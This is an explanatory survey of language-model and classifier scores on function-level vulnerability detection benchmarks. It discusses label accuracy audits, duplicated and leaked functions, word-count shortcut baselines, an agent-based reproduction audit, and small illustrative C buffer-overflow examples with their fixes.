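# How language models score on realistic vulnerability detection benchmarks

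## The task, the datasets and the first high scores

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or run their own code. Researchers have trained neural networks, and more recently language models, to find such flaws by reading source code. Most of this work uses function-level detection, in which the model receives only the text of a single function, a named block of a program, and has to decide whether it contains a vulnerability. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, defined the task as binary classification. Each sample pairs a function c with a label y, which is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if it is not, and the model learns to predict y from c. The model does not have to name the flaw or identify the line where it occurs.

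The function below, invented for illustration and written in C, copies a user's name out of a network packet.

```c
int read_name(const char *packet, size_t len)
{
    char name[32];

    memcpy(name, packet, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return register_user(name);
}
```

The array `name` has room for 32 bytes, but `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into it whatever `len` happens to be. If `len` is 32 or more, the function writes past the end of the array and over whatever the program keeps next to it in memory. The repair is a bounds check:

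```c
int read_name(const char *packet, size_t len)
{
    char name[32];

    if (len >= sizeof(name))
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, packet, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return register_user(name);
}
```

A model that does the task well should answer "vulnerable" to the first version and "not vulnerable" to the second. Real cases can be harder to see. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reproduces one from pppd, a Linux program that handles point-to-point network connections. The code already had a length check before the copy, but the check compared the wrong quantities, and an earlier test in the same function meant its condition could never be true. The fix rewrote that one condition.

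The pppd flaw is listed as CVE-2020-8597. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public record of one known vulnerability. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes these records with a description, a severity score and usually one or more CWE numbers. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category of weakness. The invented function above would fall under CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. When an open-source project repairs a vulnerability, the record can also gain a link to the fixing commit, the code change that made the repair. Records and commits do not always correspond one to one. Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021), in *CVEfixes*, collected 5,365 CVE records and 5,495 fixing commits from 1,754 projects, and found that some commits repaired several vulnerabilities and some vulnerabilities took several commits to repair.

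### From fixing commits to labelled functions

Training a model takes thousands of labelled functions, and paying experts to read that many is very expensive. Nearly all the large datasets rely instead on fixing commits, which are a cheaper source of labels. Suppose the invented function `read_name` sits in a file with `send_reply` and `close_session`, and a fixing commit changes only `read_name`. The dataset builder finds the commit through a CVE record or a project's list of security issues, retrieves the file from before and after the commit, and picks out every function that changed. The old version of `read_name` is labelled "vulnerable", while the new version and the two unchanged functions are labelled "benign". This one fix therefore produces four samples, of which one is labelled vulnerable.

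This procedure labels `read_name` as vulnerable without requiring anyone to read it and decide that it is dangerous. If the same commit had also tidied some spacing in `close_session`, the procedure would have labeled the old version of that function as vulnerable too, so some labels are bound to be wrong.

Most of the research uses a handful of such datasets. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed the leading software engineering and security venues from 2020 to 2024 and narrowed more than 2,500 search hits to 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection. Of these, 88% treated the problem as function-level detection, as did 95% of those from 2024. BigVul and Devign each appeared in 36 of the papers and ReVeal in 22; 53 papers used at least one of the three. Researchers still use ReVeal. *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State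 Space Models*, from January 2026, describes models trained only on that dataset.

The table gives the five datasets that matter most here. The function counts follow Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*.

| Dataset | Year | Where the labels come from | Functions | Labelled vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 2019 | Commits in FFmpeg and QEMU, sorted by hand | 26,037 | 47.9% |
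| BigVul | 2020 | CVE records, 348 projects | 264,919 | 4.5% |
| ReVeal | 2020 | Security issues of Chromium and Debian | 18,169 | 9.2% |
| CVEfixes (C/C++ part) | 2021 | CVE records, 564 projects | 168,089 | about 5% |
| DiverseVul | 2023 | Two security issue trackers, 797 projects | 349,437 | 5.4% |

The figures vary between papers, probably because groups use differently filtered copies of the datasets. The 47.9% for Devign comes from Risse and colleagues, while the counts in Chen and colleagues come to about 46%. BigVul appears elsewhere with 188,636 functions.

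Devign was built differently from the other datasets. Zhou and colleagues searched the commit messages of four C projects for security-related keywords, and four professional security researchers spent about 600 hours sorting the matching commits into those that fix a vulnerability and those that do not. The vulnerable samples are the functions changed by fixing commits, and the benign samples are the functions changed by the other commits, all as they stood before the change. Each function therefore took its label from the researchers' judgement of the whole commit. By design, the benign samples include neither patched versions of vulnerable functions nor unchanged neighbouring functions, which is why the two classes are almost equal in size. The team released the functions from two of the four projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of benchmarks for code models,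 distributes the same data with a fixed split into training and test functions, so a "CodeXGLUE" score for vulnerability detection is a Devign score.

DiverseVul follows the standard recipe but selects commits more carefully. Chen and colleagues discarded links to commits that issue comments described as having introduced a vulnerability, checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions, and removed exact duplicates. That left 7,514 commits, from which they took every changed function and every unchanged function in the same files.

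### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

How much a score means depends on what share of the functions are vulnerable. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, which is close to the proportion in BigVul. If a model flags 60 functions and 30 of them are vulnerable, it has missed 20 vulnerable functions, raised 30 false alarms and correctly cleared the other 920.

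| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all functions | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| Precision | correct flags ÷ all flags | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Recall | correct flags ÷ all vulnerable functions | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 54.5% |

A program that flags nothing would also reach 95% accuracy on this test set, since 950 of the functions are benign, so researchers usually report F1 on BigVul, ReVeal and DiverseVul. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is low if either is low, and correctly cleared functions do not affect it. On Devign, where the classes are nearly balanced, they usually report accuracy.

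The models that produce these scores fall into two groups. The first is fine-tuned classifiers, which researchers have trained further on labelled functions to output "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". PDBERT, introduced in *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks* (2024), is typical. Its developers first train it on C and C++ code without vulnerability labels to predict hidden words, which statements control whether others run, and where each value comes from. They then attach a small new network that turns the model's internal representation into a verdict, and train it on functions from the dataset in question. PDBERT reads at most the first 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a function.

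A prompted model is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that is given the function and a plain-language question without being trained on the dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. A fine-tuned classifier can learn anything that separates the two labels in its training data, including patterns unrelated to security, and those patterns will usually recur in a test set drawn from the same source. A prompted model has not learned these patterns, unless its general training included the dataset. The early high scores all came from models trained on the data.

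### The first high scores

By 2020, papers had claimed up to 95% accuracy, in some cases on artificial code written to demonstrate flaws. On real code, Zhou and colleagues reported 72.26% accuracy and 73.26% F1 across their four projects for their model, also named Devign. It is a graph neural network that represents a function as a graph of connected statements and variables. When they changed the test data so that only 10% of the functions were vulnerable, its F1 fell to 27.25%. They also tested it on 112 functions from 40 recent CVEs, all of them vulnerable, and its accuracy was 74.11%. They took this as a sign that it could discover new vulnerabilities, but a program that flags every function would have scored 100% on the same test.

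Risse and colleagues list PDBERT's 67.61% as the best published accuracy on the public part of the Devign data. In the same comparison, the older pre-trained models CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT reach 62.08% and 64.02%. These scores are modest, since labeling every function as not vulnerable would achieve between 52% and 54%.

Very high scores first appeared on BigVul. In *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2022) built DeepDFA, a small graph network that imitates dataflow analysis, the classical technique of tracking which assignments to a variable can reach which later uses. They compared DeepDFA with fine-tuned language models, then combined it with them by feeding both representations into one classifier.

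| Model on BigVul | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 21.04% | 68.48% | 12.91% |
| DeepDFA | 68.26% | 53.98% | 92.81% |
| LineVul | 93.23% | 97.32% | 89.48% |
| UniXcoder | 95.11% | 96.96% | 93.34% |
| DeepDFA with UniXcoder | 96.46% | 97.82% | 95.14% |

The 96.46% in the last row became the score to beat. Later papers often credit it to DeepDFA, but it came from combining DeepDFA with UniXcoder, a language model pre-trained on code that had reached 95.11% on its own. Taken at face value, the result means that a program can read a single function from a large C project and almost always be right when it flags the function as vulnerable, while missing one vulnerability in twenty.

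*Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks* reports a best F1 on BigVul of 59.41%, from PDBERT, and 54.48% for CodeBERT, more than twice CodeBERT's score in the table above. The two papers each made their own split of BigVul into training and test functions. LineVul, which scores 93.23%, is itself built on CodeBERT. This wide a spread suggests that the details of the set-up matter at least as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues merged DiverseVul with five earlier datasets and removed duplicates, and the best of the 11 model designs they trained reached only 47.15% F1. It wrongly flagged about 3.5% of benign functions, which in a project with tens of thousands of functions comes to hundreds of false alarms, more than most analysts would be willing to work through.

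Early results also suggested that high scores did not carry over to other code. Chakraborty and colleagues ran VulDeePecker, a 2018 detector with a published precision of 86.9%, on real-world code. Its precision dropped to 11.12%, and retraining it on real-world data raised that only to 17.68%. Steenhoek and colleagues tested their models on DbgBench, a collection of real bugs in C programs whose locations several developers had agreed on. DeepDFA detected an average of 8.7 of the 17 buggy functions over three training runs, while LineVul and UniXcoder detected none.

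The test used only seventeen functions, and DbgBench covers bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities. Even so, a result of zero is hard to reconcile with a recall of around 90% on BigVul. Wrong labels and duplicated functions are obvious possible causes. Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset to reduce both, and a model that had done well on BigVul scored an F1 of only about 3% on it. If LineVul and UniXcoder had not learned to recognise a missing bounds check, it is unclear what their BigVul scores measured.

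## How many functions labelled vulnerable really are

Many of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable contain no vulnerability, so a model can match the dataset's labels almost perfectly and still be wrong about the code. Researchers usually measure this problem with label accuracy, the share of functions labelled vulnerable that experts find to be vulnerable. If experts read 50 such functions and find a vulnerability in 30, label accuracy is 60%. The measure leaves out functions labelled benign, because no known method can show that a piece of code is free of vulnerabilities.

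### Three audits

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, drew 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers read each function with its fixing commit and any vulnerability report, and checked whether the changed lines were related to the reported problem. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the problem. They counted the label as correct when they could not settle a case, such as whether the caller of a vulnerable function is itself vulnerable.

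By this standard, 80% of the labels in Devign were accurate, 54.3% in BigVul and 28.6% in D2A. D2A takes its labels from the warnings of a static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. The often-quoted range of 20% to 71% inaccurate labels runs from Devign to D2A. The fourth dataset, Juliet, consists of artificial programs written around known flaws, and its labels had no errors.

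Ding and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a function as vulnerable only if it is a security risk by itself. They read 50 functions from each dataset they audited. Three annotators decided by majority vote for every dataset except SVEN, a small one whose builders had checked every function by hand. Ding and colleagues accepted 24% of the labels they checked in the CodeXGLUE copy of Devign and 94% of those in SVEN.

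The figures for BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul were reused from work Chen and colleagues had published a year earlier, and some are based on very few functions. Chen and colleagues read 50 functions from DiverseVul and another 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and a similar dataset, CrossVul, combined. Their percentages for BigVul are consistent with 8 of 32 functions being correctly labelled. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 13% to 42%, so the much-cited 25% is a rough estimate.

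Risse and colleagues used the largest samples, 100 functions each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers read all 300 independently, which took more than 150 hours. They called a function vulnerable if it was the source of the flaw, even if they had to look at other parts of the program to recognize the flaw. If a check in either the called function or its caller would have fixed the flaw, they counted only the called function as vulnerable.

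| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54.3% | 25% | – | 39% |
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |
| CVEfixes | – | 51.7% | – | – |
| SVEN | – | – | 94% | – |

### Why the audits disagree

On BigVul, different samples explain little of the gap between 54.3% and 39%. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) matched the functions and found that all 70 read by Croft and colleagues were among the 100 read by Risse and colleagues. The two teams gave the same verdict on 77.1% of those 70, compared with about 49% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of these functions are hard to judge, since even two readers on the same team, following the same rule, reached a kappa of only 0.63 or 0.64 before discussing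 their differences.

The gap on Devign is far wider, from 24% to 80%. Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable, which rules out Risse and colleagues' suggestion that they had also counted benign functions, whose labels are more often right. Ding and colleagues point mainly to their own stricter rule, under which they rejected the vulnerable label for callers of vulnerable functions and for functions that contribute to a flaw without being dangerous alone. In one denial-of-service case, the function labelled vulnerable only shifted some values, while the danger came from repeated calls to a different function.

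But the stricter rule explains only part of the difference. In Ding and colleagues' sample, 18% of the functions were part of a vulnerability spread across several functions. Counting all of those as vulnerable would raise label accuracy from 24% to 42%, which is close to the 47% that Risse and colleagues found but well below 80%.

Most of the remaining difference between the studies is in how many functions they trace to commits that did not fix a vulnerability. Ding and colleagues judged 58% of their Devign sample irrelevant to security, mostly because of such commits. Risse and colleagues traced 27 of their 100 functions to them. The percentages in Croft and colleagues' breakdown imply only 5 out of 70.

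Devign has no CVE records, so the commit message may be the only description of what was wrong. A reader who checks only whether the code change fits the message can mistake a commit that tidies up memory handling for a security fix. Ding and colleagues found commits labelled as vulnerability fixes that only added instrumentation for memory management or removed old leak-checking code. For Devign, the estimates by Ding and colleagues and by Risse and colleagues seem more convincing than the 80% figure, although they differ from each other by a factor of two.

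### Where the wrong labels come from

Risse and colleagues sorted the mislabelled functions in their samples by cause.

| Cause | BigVul (61 wrong) | Devign (50 wrong) | DiverseVul (35 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit fixes no vulnerability | 13 (21%) | 27 (54%) | 1 (3%) |
| Structural change that follows from a fix | 29 (48%) | 19 (38%) | 23 (66%) |
| Unrelated edit in the same commit | 19 (31%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (31%) |

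DiverseVul's builders chose commits carefully, which shows in the top row. Their care did little to prevent errors from the other two causes, which arise even when the commit is a genuine security fix. BigVul has a particular problem with Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, which supplies 36% of its vulnerable entries. Croft and colleagues found that most of the Chromium vulnerability reports they checked led to the wrong commit, apparently because the project's main repository is not on GitHub.

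Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the labels they checked in DiverseVul were wrong because the commit had changed only the function's spacing.

Structural changes are harder to filter out because they are part of the repair. Risse and colleagues give the example of a fix that adds a buffer-size parameter to a function. The invented code below illustrates this.

```c
void copy_label(char *out, const char *label)
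{
    strcpy(out, label);
}

void log_peer(const struct peer *p)
{
    char line[64];

    copy_label(line, p->label);
    write_log(line);
}
```

`copy_label` copies text into `out` without knowing how much room there is. The developer repairs it by passing in the size:

```c
void copy_label(char *out, size_t size, const char *label)
{
    snprintf(out, size, "%s", label);
}

void log_peer(const struct peer *p)
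{
    char line[64];

    copy_label(line, sizeof(line), p->label);
    write_log(line);
}
```

Every call to `copy_label` now needs an extra argument, or the program will not compile. If five functions call it, the fixing commit changes six functions, and the standard method labels the old versions of all six "vulnerable". Under Risse and colleagues' rule, only `copy_label` counts as vulnerable, so label accuracy for this commit is one in six, or about 17%. Croft and colleagues, who accepted the label when they were unsure about a caller, might have accepted all six.

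The new version of `log_peer` enters the dataset as benign. Training on both versions rewards a model for labelling the function vulnerable when the call has two arguments and benign when it has three. A missing size argument is a reasonable hint of danger in C, which is partly why auditors disagree about callers. But the flaw is in `copy_label`, which is not in the model's input when it classifies `log_peer`.

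### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels limit the F1 that even a perfect detector can reach. In a hypothetical test set, 100 functions are labelled vulnerable. We assume that 25 of these labels are right, the proportion Chen and colleagues estimated for BigVul, and that all the "benign" labels are right. A detector that flags every truly vulnerable function and nothing else would flag only those 25. Its precision would be 1, its recall 0.25, and its F1 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40.

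In general, if *a* is the label accuracy, the perfect detector's F1 is 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*).

| Label accuracy | Where the estimate comes from | F1 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | BigVul, Chen and colleagues | 0.40 |
| 39% | BigVul, Risse and colleagues | 0.56 |
| 54.3% | BigVul, Croft and colleagues | 0.70 |
| 65% | DiverseVul, Risse and colleagues | 0.79 |

A model can beat these values only by flagging functions that are labelled vulnerable but are not. The record score on BigVul, 96.46% from DeepDFA combined with UniXcoder, is above even the highest of them. That model had a recall of 95.14%, so it missed about 5 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable. On Croft and colleagues' lenient estimate, about 46 of those 100 are not vulnerable, so even if all 5 misses were among them, the model still flagged 41 of the 46. It also had a precision of 97.82%, so it rarely flagged a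 function labelled benign. If the test set is about as accurate as the audited sample, the model had found some way of recognising functions that fixing commits had changed, whether or not they were vulnerable.

The assumption that benign labels are correct does not always hold. Croft and colleagues found functions in BigVul that were labelled benign because a commit left them unchanged, but in which someone later reported a vulnerability. A perfect detector would flag these functions, and each would count as a false positive. BigVul has about 21 functions labelled benign for every one labelled vulnerable, so if even 1% of those benign labels were wrong, the F1 of 0.40 would drop to about 0.34.

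The same reasoning applies to accuracy, the usual measure on Devign. If only 24% of the vulnerable labels are correct, as Ding and colleagues reported, and all the benign labels are correct, a perfect detector would reach an accuracy of about 64%, less than the 67.61% published for PDBERT. With the 47% reported by Risse and colleagues, it would reach about 75%.

In two experiments, LineVul scored lower against corrected labels than against the original ones, which is consistent with the arithmetic. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on each dataset and scored it on the functions they had checked by hand, once with the original labels and once with their corrections. Its precision fell by 29% on Devign and by 50% on BigVul. Zhang and Chen scored the same LineVul predictions on BigVul against the original labels and their own corrected ones. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47 and F1 from 0.86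 to 0.59. They had removed functions whose labels they could not settle, so the corrected labels are not the only cause of the drop.

### PrimeVul's two rules

Checking every label by hand is accurate but slow, so SVEN has only 803 vulnerable functions. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues looked for automatic rules that would avoid the worst mistakes. They pooled the commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, but left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it met at least one of two rules.

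- **OneFunc:** the function is the only one that the security-related commit changed.
- **NVDCheck:** the description in the National Vulnerability Database names the function. It is also enough for the description to name the file, provided the commit changed no other function in that file.

OneFunc removes the problem of edited callers because it only accepts commits that change a single function. NVDCheck can pick the right function out of a larger commit, but it relies on an expert having already written down where the flaw is. In the `copy_label` example, OneFunc would reject the commit. NVDCheck would label `copy_label` vulnerable, but not its five callers, if the CVE description mentioned `copy_label` by name.

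Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions from each rule in the same way as for the older datasets. They accepted 43 of the OneFunc labels (86%) and 46 of the NVDCheck labels (92%). This difference is too small to show that either rule is better. Three of the seven wrong OneFunc labels were on functions irrelevant to security, since a commit can change a single function without repairing a vulnerability in it.

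PrimeVul drops a commit entirely if none of its functions satisfies either rule. It ends up with 6,968 vulnerable functions from 6,827 commits, or almost one per commit, whereas DiverseVul has about 2.5. A flaw whose fix requires coordinated changes to several functions can enter PrimeVul only if its CVE description names a function or file. PrimeVul therefore over-represents vulnerabilities with small, local fixes, though these are arguably the fairest cases for function-level detection.

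### Labels checked by running the program

All these audits depend on people reading code, and PrimeVul's builders checked their own labels. Another way to check a label is to run the program and see whether the fault occurs. Zhang and Chen did this in 2026 for all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in their copies of BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, whereas the manual audits had sampled at most 100 functions per dataset.

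They used an AI agent, the language model Claude Opus 5 with access to a command line and testing tools. For each function, the agent rebuilds the program from just before and just after the fixing commit. It studies the fix, writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw, and runs the old version, usually revising the input several times. For memory errors it uses a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. If an input triggers the flaw, the agent repeats the test on the fixed version.

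A label counts as confirmed if the test exposes a real defect and the evidence ties that defect to the labelled function. A label is rejected after a failed attempt only if the test executed the disputed lines with an input aimed at the suspected flaw and a tool able to detect it, and the agent explains from the source code why the label is wrong. Otherwise the label stays unresolved.

One of their examples comes from zstd, a compression library. The listed fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, but three of the edits only added debugging messages. The agent's first attempt failed because its small test program made the illegal memory write itself, so the sanitizer had flagged an error in the test, not in zstd. A later input made `ZSTD_buildCTable` write one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error.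 The other three functions ran their disputed lines without a fault, so the agent rejected their labels.

| Dataset | Functions tested | Confirmed | Label rejected | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The result for BigVul is close to the 39% that Risse and colleagues found by reading the functions. The true share could be from 40.5% to 56.6%, depending on the unresolved cases, so the older figure of 25% looks too low. The range for DiverseVul is much wider, from 55.7% to 89.4%. Both ranges assume that the agent's decisions are correct and use its definition of a vulnerable function, which is looser than the one in the human audits. Under that definition, a function counts as vulnerable even if its defect is not the one in the CVE record, the fix does not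 remove the defect, or an attacker cannot reach it.

That difference in definition shows in the verdicts. The agent and Risse and colleagues both reached a decision on 92 BigVul functions and disagreed on 21. In 17 of those cases, the agent had confirmed as vulnerable a function that Risse and colleagues considered secure. For seven of the 17, they had placed the CVE's flaw in another function of the same commit, and for the other ten they did not think the commit was a security fix.

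The agent confirmed 92.2% of PrimeVul's labels, which supports the builders' own estimate, allowing for some error. Zhang and Chen reviewed 100 of these confirmations without seeing the agent's decisions, and found that the evidence supported 91. If that rate held for all the confirmations, about 84% of PrimeVul's labels would still be confirmed after review. In one of the other nine cases, the fault occurred in the caller before the labelled function received the disputed input. The reviewers had also helped write the criteria. The agent decided each case only once, so it is unknown how often a second run would change the verdict. The whole audit cost about $60,000 and took roughly 20 minutes of agent time per function.

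Running the code also exposed a type of error that label accuracy does not normally capture. One BigVul entry contains only 23 of the original function's 129 lines. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, so the label fits the full function but not the text a model receives.

ARVO collects reproducible vulnerabilities, starting from program failures instead of labels. The failures come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the inputs that make them fail. According to Zhang and Chen, ARVO rebuilds the old program, replays the recorded input before and after the repair, and locates the change that fixed the failure. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses 1,408 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions extracted from ARVO, plus 133 that Cichoń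 and Dmitruk reproduced themselves under a sanitizer. These 1,541 pairs make up 27% of their test collection, and the other 4,164 take their labels from commits.

A reproduced crash is strong evidence that the program had a flaw and that the repair removed it, but it does not show which function was at fault. If the repair to `copy_label` had come from OSS-Fuzz, the old program would crash and the new one would not, but all six changed functions would still be candidates for the label. Zhang and Chen therefore required separate evidence connecting a fault to a function, while Cichoń and Dmitruk used the ARVO pairs as published.

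## Duplicates, leakage and shortcuts in the datasets

Even if every label were correct, a model could score well on these datasets without detecting vulnerabilities. The training set may contain a copy of the test function, other functions from the same fixing commit that had the same flaw repaired in the same way, or code written after the test code, including later repairs. The vulnerable functions may also share traits unrelated to security, such as their length or the names they use.

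Training data leaks information about the test set when it includes copies of test samples, code from the same commits, or code written later than the test samples. Even without leakage, a model can score higher by using a feature that merely correlates with the label.

### Copied functions

Ding and colleagues took each vulnerable function in the test sets of four datasets and searched the matching training set for an exact copy, ignoring differences in spacing. They used the published splits for BigVul and CodeXGLUE and split the other two datasets at random.

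| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with a copy in the training set |
|---|---|
| CVEfixes | 18.9% |
| BigVul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| Devign (CodeXGLUE) | 0.6% |

The figure for DiverseVul is 3.3% even though its builders had removed duplicates, because their method caught only exact copies. They compared MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints of each function's text. Identical texts have the same hash, but a single extra space produces a completely different one. If one copy of `read_name` is indented with tabs and another with spaces, their hashes differ and both copies stay in the dataset.

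Ding and colleagues found duplicates in both Devign and BigVul. In Devign, two commits fixed the same CVE, which put one sample in the training set and its copy in the test set. In BigVul, identical functions had contradictory labels, with one copy taken from before a commit and the other from after a different commit. Contradictory labels like these would lower a model's score.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) checked seven datasets in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* and found that 54% of the before-and-after pairs in CVEfixes were duplicates. They also report that the two versions are identical in 94% of BigVul's pairs (177,842), but this is probably not a sign of leakage. That count is almost exactly the number of functions BigVul labels benign, and the fixing commits never changed most of those functions.

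Copies also occur across datasets. About 70% of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul also appear in DiverseVul, one of its sources. The two datasets therefore need to be deduplicated against each other before a model trained on DiverseVul is tested on PrimeVul.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes a direct test of how duplicates between training and test data affect scores. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code, on Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, adding 20% to 100% of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share they added.

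Exact copies alone cannot explain the high scores on BigVul. A model that recognised every exact copy in the published split and nothing else would have a recall of 12.7%, while the model with the record score reached 95.14%. The 12.7% figure excludes near-copies, which may contribute more.

### Shared commits and later code

Many researchers split their data at random by function, so functions from the same commit can end up in both the training and test sets. If four of the five callers of `copy_label` are in the training set and one is in the test set, the model can classify the fifth correctly from the number of arguments in the call alone. Ding and colleagues found a real case in QEMU, where one commit fixed the same flaw in several functions that the random split then spread across the training, validation and test sets.

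A random split also lets a model train on code written after the code it is tested on, which Ding and colleagues call time travel. The patched `read_name` could be in the training set while the older, vulnerable version is in the test set. This might hurt the model, since it has learned to label nearly identical code benign. Other information from later code would more plausibly help. For example, once a project has replaced a risky helper function everywhere, the old function's name becomes a reliable sign of code from before the repair, which a detector in real use would not have.

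For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed all spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function before hashing it. They discarded any function that had the same hash before and after the commit, because only its formatting had changed. They then kept one function per hash across all the source datasets, and deduplicated again after labelling.

They split the resulting dataset by commit date, without dividing any commit between sets. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% the validation set (used for tuning), and the most recent 10% the test set. The test set contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, and none of the vulnerable functions has an exact copy in the training set.

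This kind of hashing misses a duplicate with a renamed variable. *SAGE* (2026) describes a stricter filter for BigVul and PrimeVul, meant to remove any training function equivalent in meaning to a test function. A date split also leaves some similarity between the training and test sets by design. If a project repaired one unchecked copy in 2018 and a similar one in 2021, the first repair may be in the training set and the second in the test set. That seems fair, because a real detector would have the same history to learn from.

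### A classifier that only counts words

Risse and colleagues tested how well a model could detect vulnerabilities with almost no information about the code. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Its only input was the number of times each word occurs in a function. For the original `read_name`, the counts include four for `name`, three for `len` and one for `memcpy`.

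Word counts leave out the order of the code. In the patched `read_name`, the bounds check comes before the call to `memcpy`. If the check came after the call, the function would still overflow but have the same word counts, so a classifier that uses only those counts couldn't tell it from the safe version.

The table compares its scores with those of the best published models. The last column gives the approximate score for flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

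| Dataset and measure | Word counts only | Best published model | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 86% | 96.46% (DeepDFA with UniXcoder) | 9% |
| Devign, F1 | 62.2% | 67.86% (SNOPY) | 65% |
| Devign, accuracy | 63.2% | 67.61% (PDBERT) | 48% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 11.1% | 48.28% (CodeT5 Small) | 10% |

Training and testing the word-count classifier took 30 minutes on a laptop, without any pre-training. On BigVul it scored within about ten points of the record. Its 86% is also well above the 40% to 70% estimated for a perfect detector, so it must be relying on something other than the presence of a flaw. Word counts contain a good deal of incidental information, including a function's length and the project-specific names it uses.

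On Devign, accuracy is more useful than F1, because flagging every function would give a slightly higher F1 than the classifier's. The classifier's accuracy is 4.4 points below PDBERT's. On DiverseVul, the classifier did barely better than flagging everything, so word counts alone reveal very little about which functions there are vulnerable. CodeT5 Small must be using something else to reach 48.28%. That could be real signs of vulnerability, but it could also be leakage, because Chen and colleagues split DiverseVul at random.

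As Risse and colleagues point out, the experiment shows that BigVul and Devign contain shortcuts, but it does not prove that the published models use them. Tests of those models on other datasets give some further evidence that they do. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that LineVul, trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 91.00% on BigVul, 13.05% on ICVul, 1.90% on Devign, and zero on the artificial programs in Juliet. Nearly half the functions in Devign are labelled vulnerable, so an F1 of 1.90% means that LineVul flagged only about 1% of the vulnerable ones. Different labelling rules would explain some drop in F1, but hardly one this large.

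### Edits that leave the behaviour unchanged

An earlier test for shortcuts changed a function's text without changing what it does. Adding a comment to `read_name` does not affect the overflow, so a model that detects the overflow should give the same answer. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tried 11 such edits on six fine-tuned classifiers, most of which were then among the top models on CodeXGLUE. The edits included renaming the function, reordering its parameters, and inserting code that never runs.

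On Devign, the edits lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points, from 65.7%. Renaming and extra white space lowered accuracy by about one point or less, but other edits had a larger effect on some models. Adding and calling a function that does nothing lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, and pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

Risse and Böhme also applied edits to the training data. When they used the same edit in training and testing, the models recovered 69% of the lost accuracy. When they used a different edit in training, the loss grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Training on a random mix of the other edits recovered part of the lost accuracy. The models had mostly learned to ignore the specific edits in their training data.

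The small average loss of 2.5 points does not show that the remaining accuracy comes from detecting vulnerabilities. Reordering parameters would not affect a word-count classifier, and Risse and colleagues' classifier reached 63.2% on Devign, about the same as these models' average after the edits.

Risse and Böhme also built VulnPatchPairs, which pairs each vulnerable function in Devign with its patched version. They tested every combination of training and test data.

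| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 65.7% |
| Devign | VulnPatchPairs | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | VulnPatchPairs | 59.8% |
| VulnPatchPairs | Devign | 55.9% |

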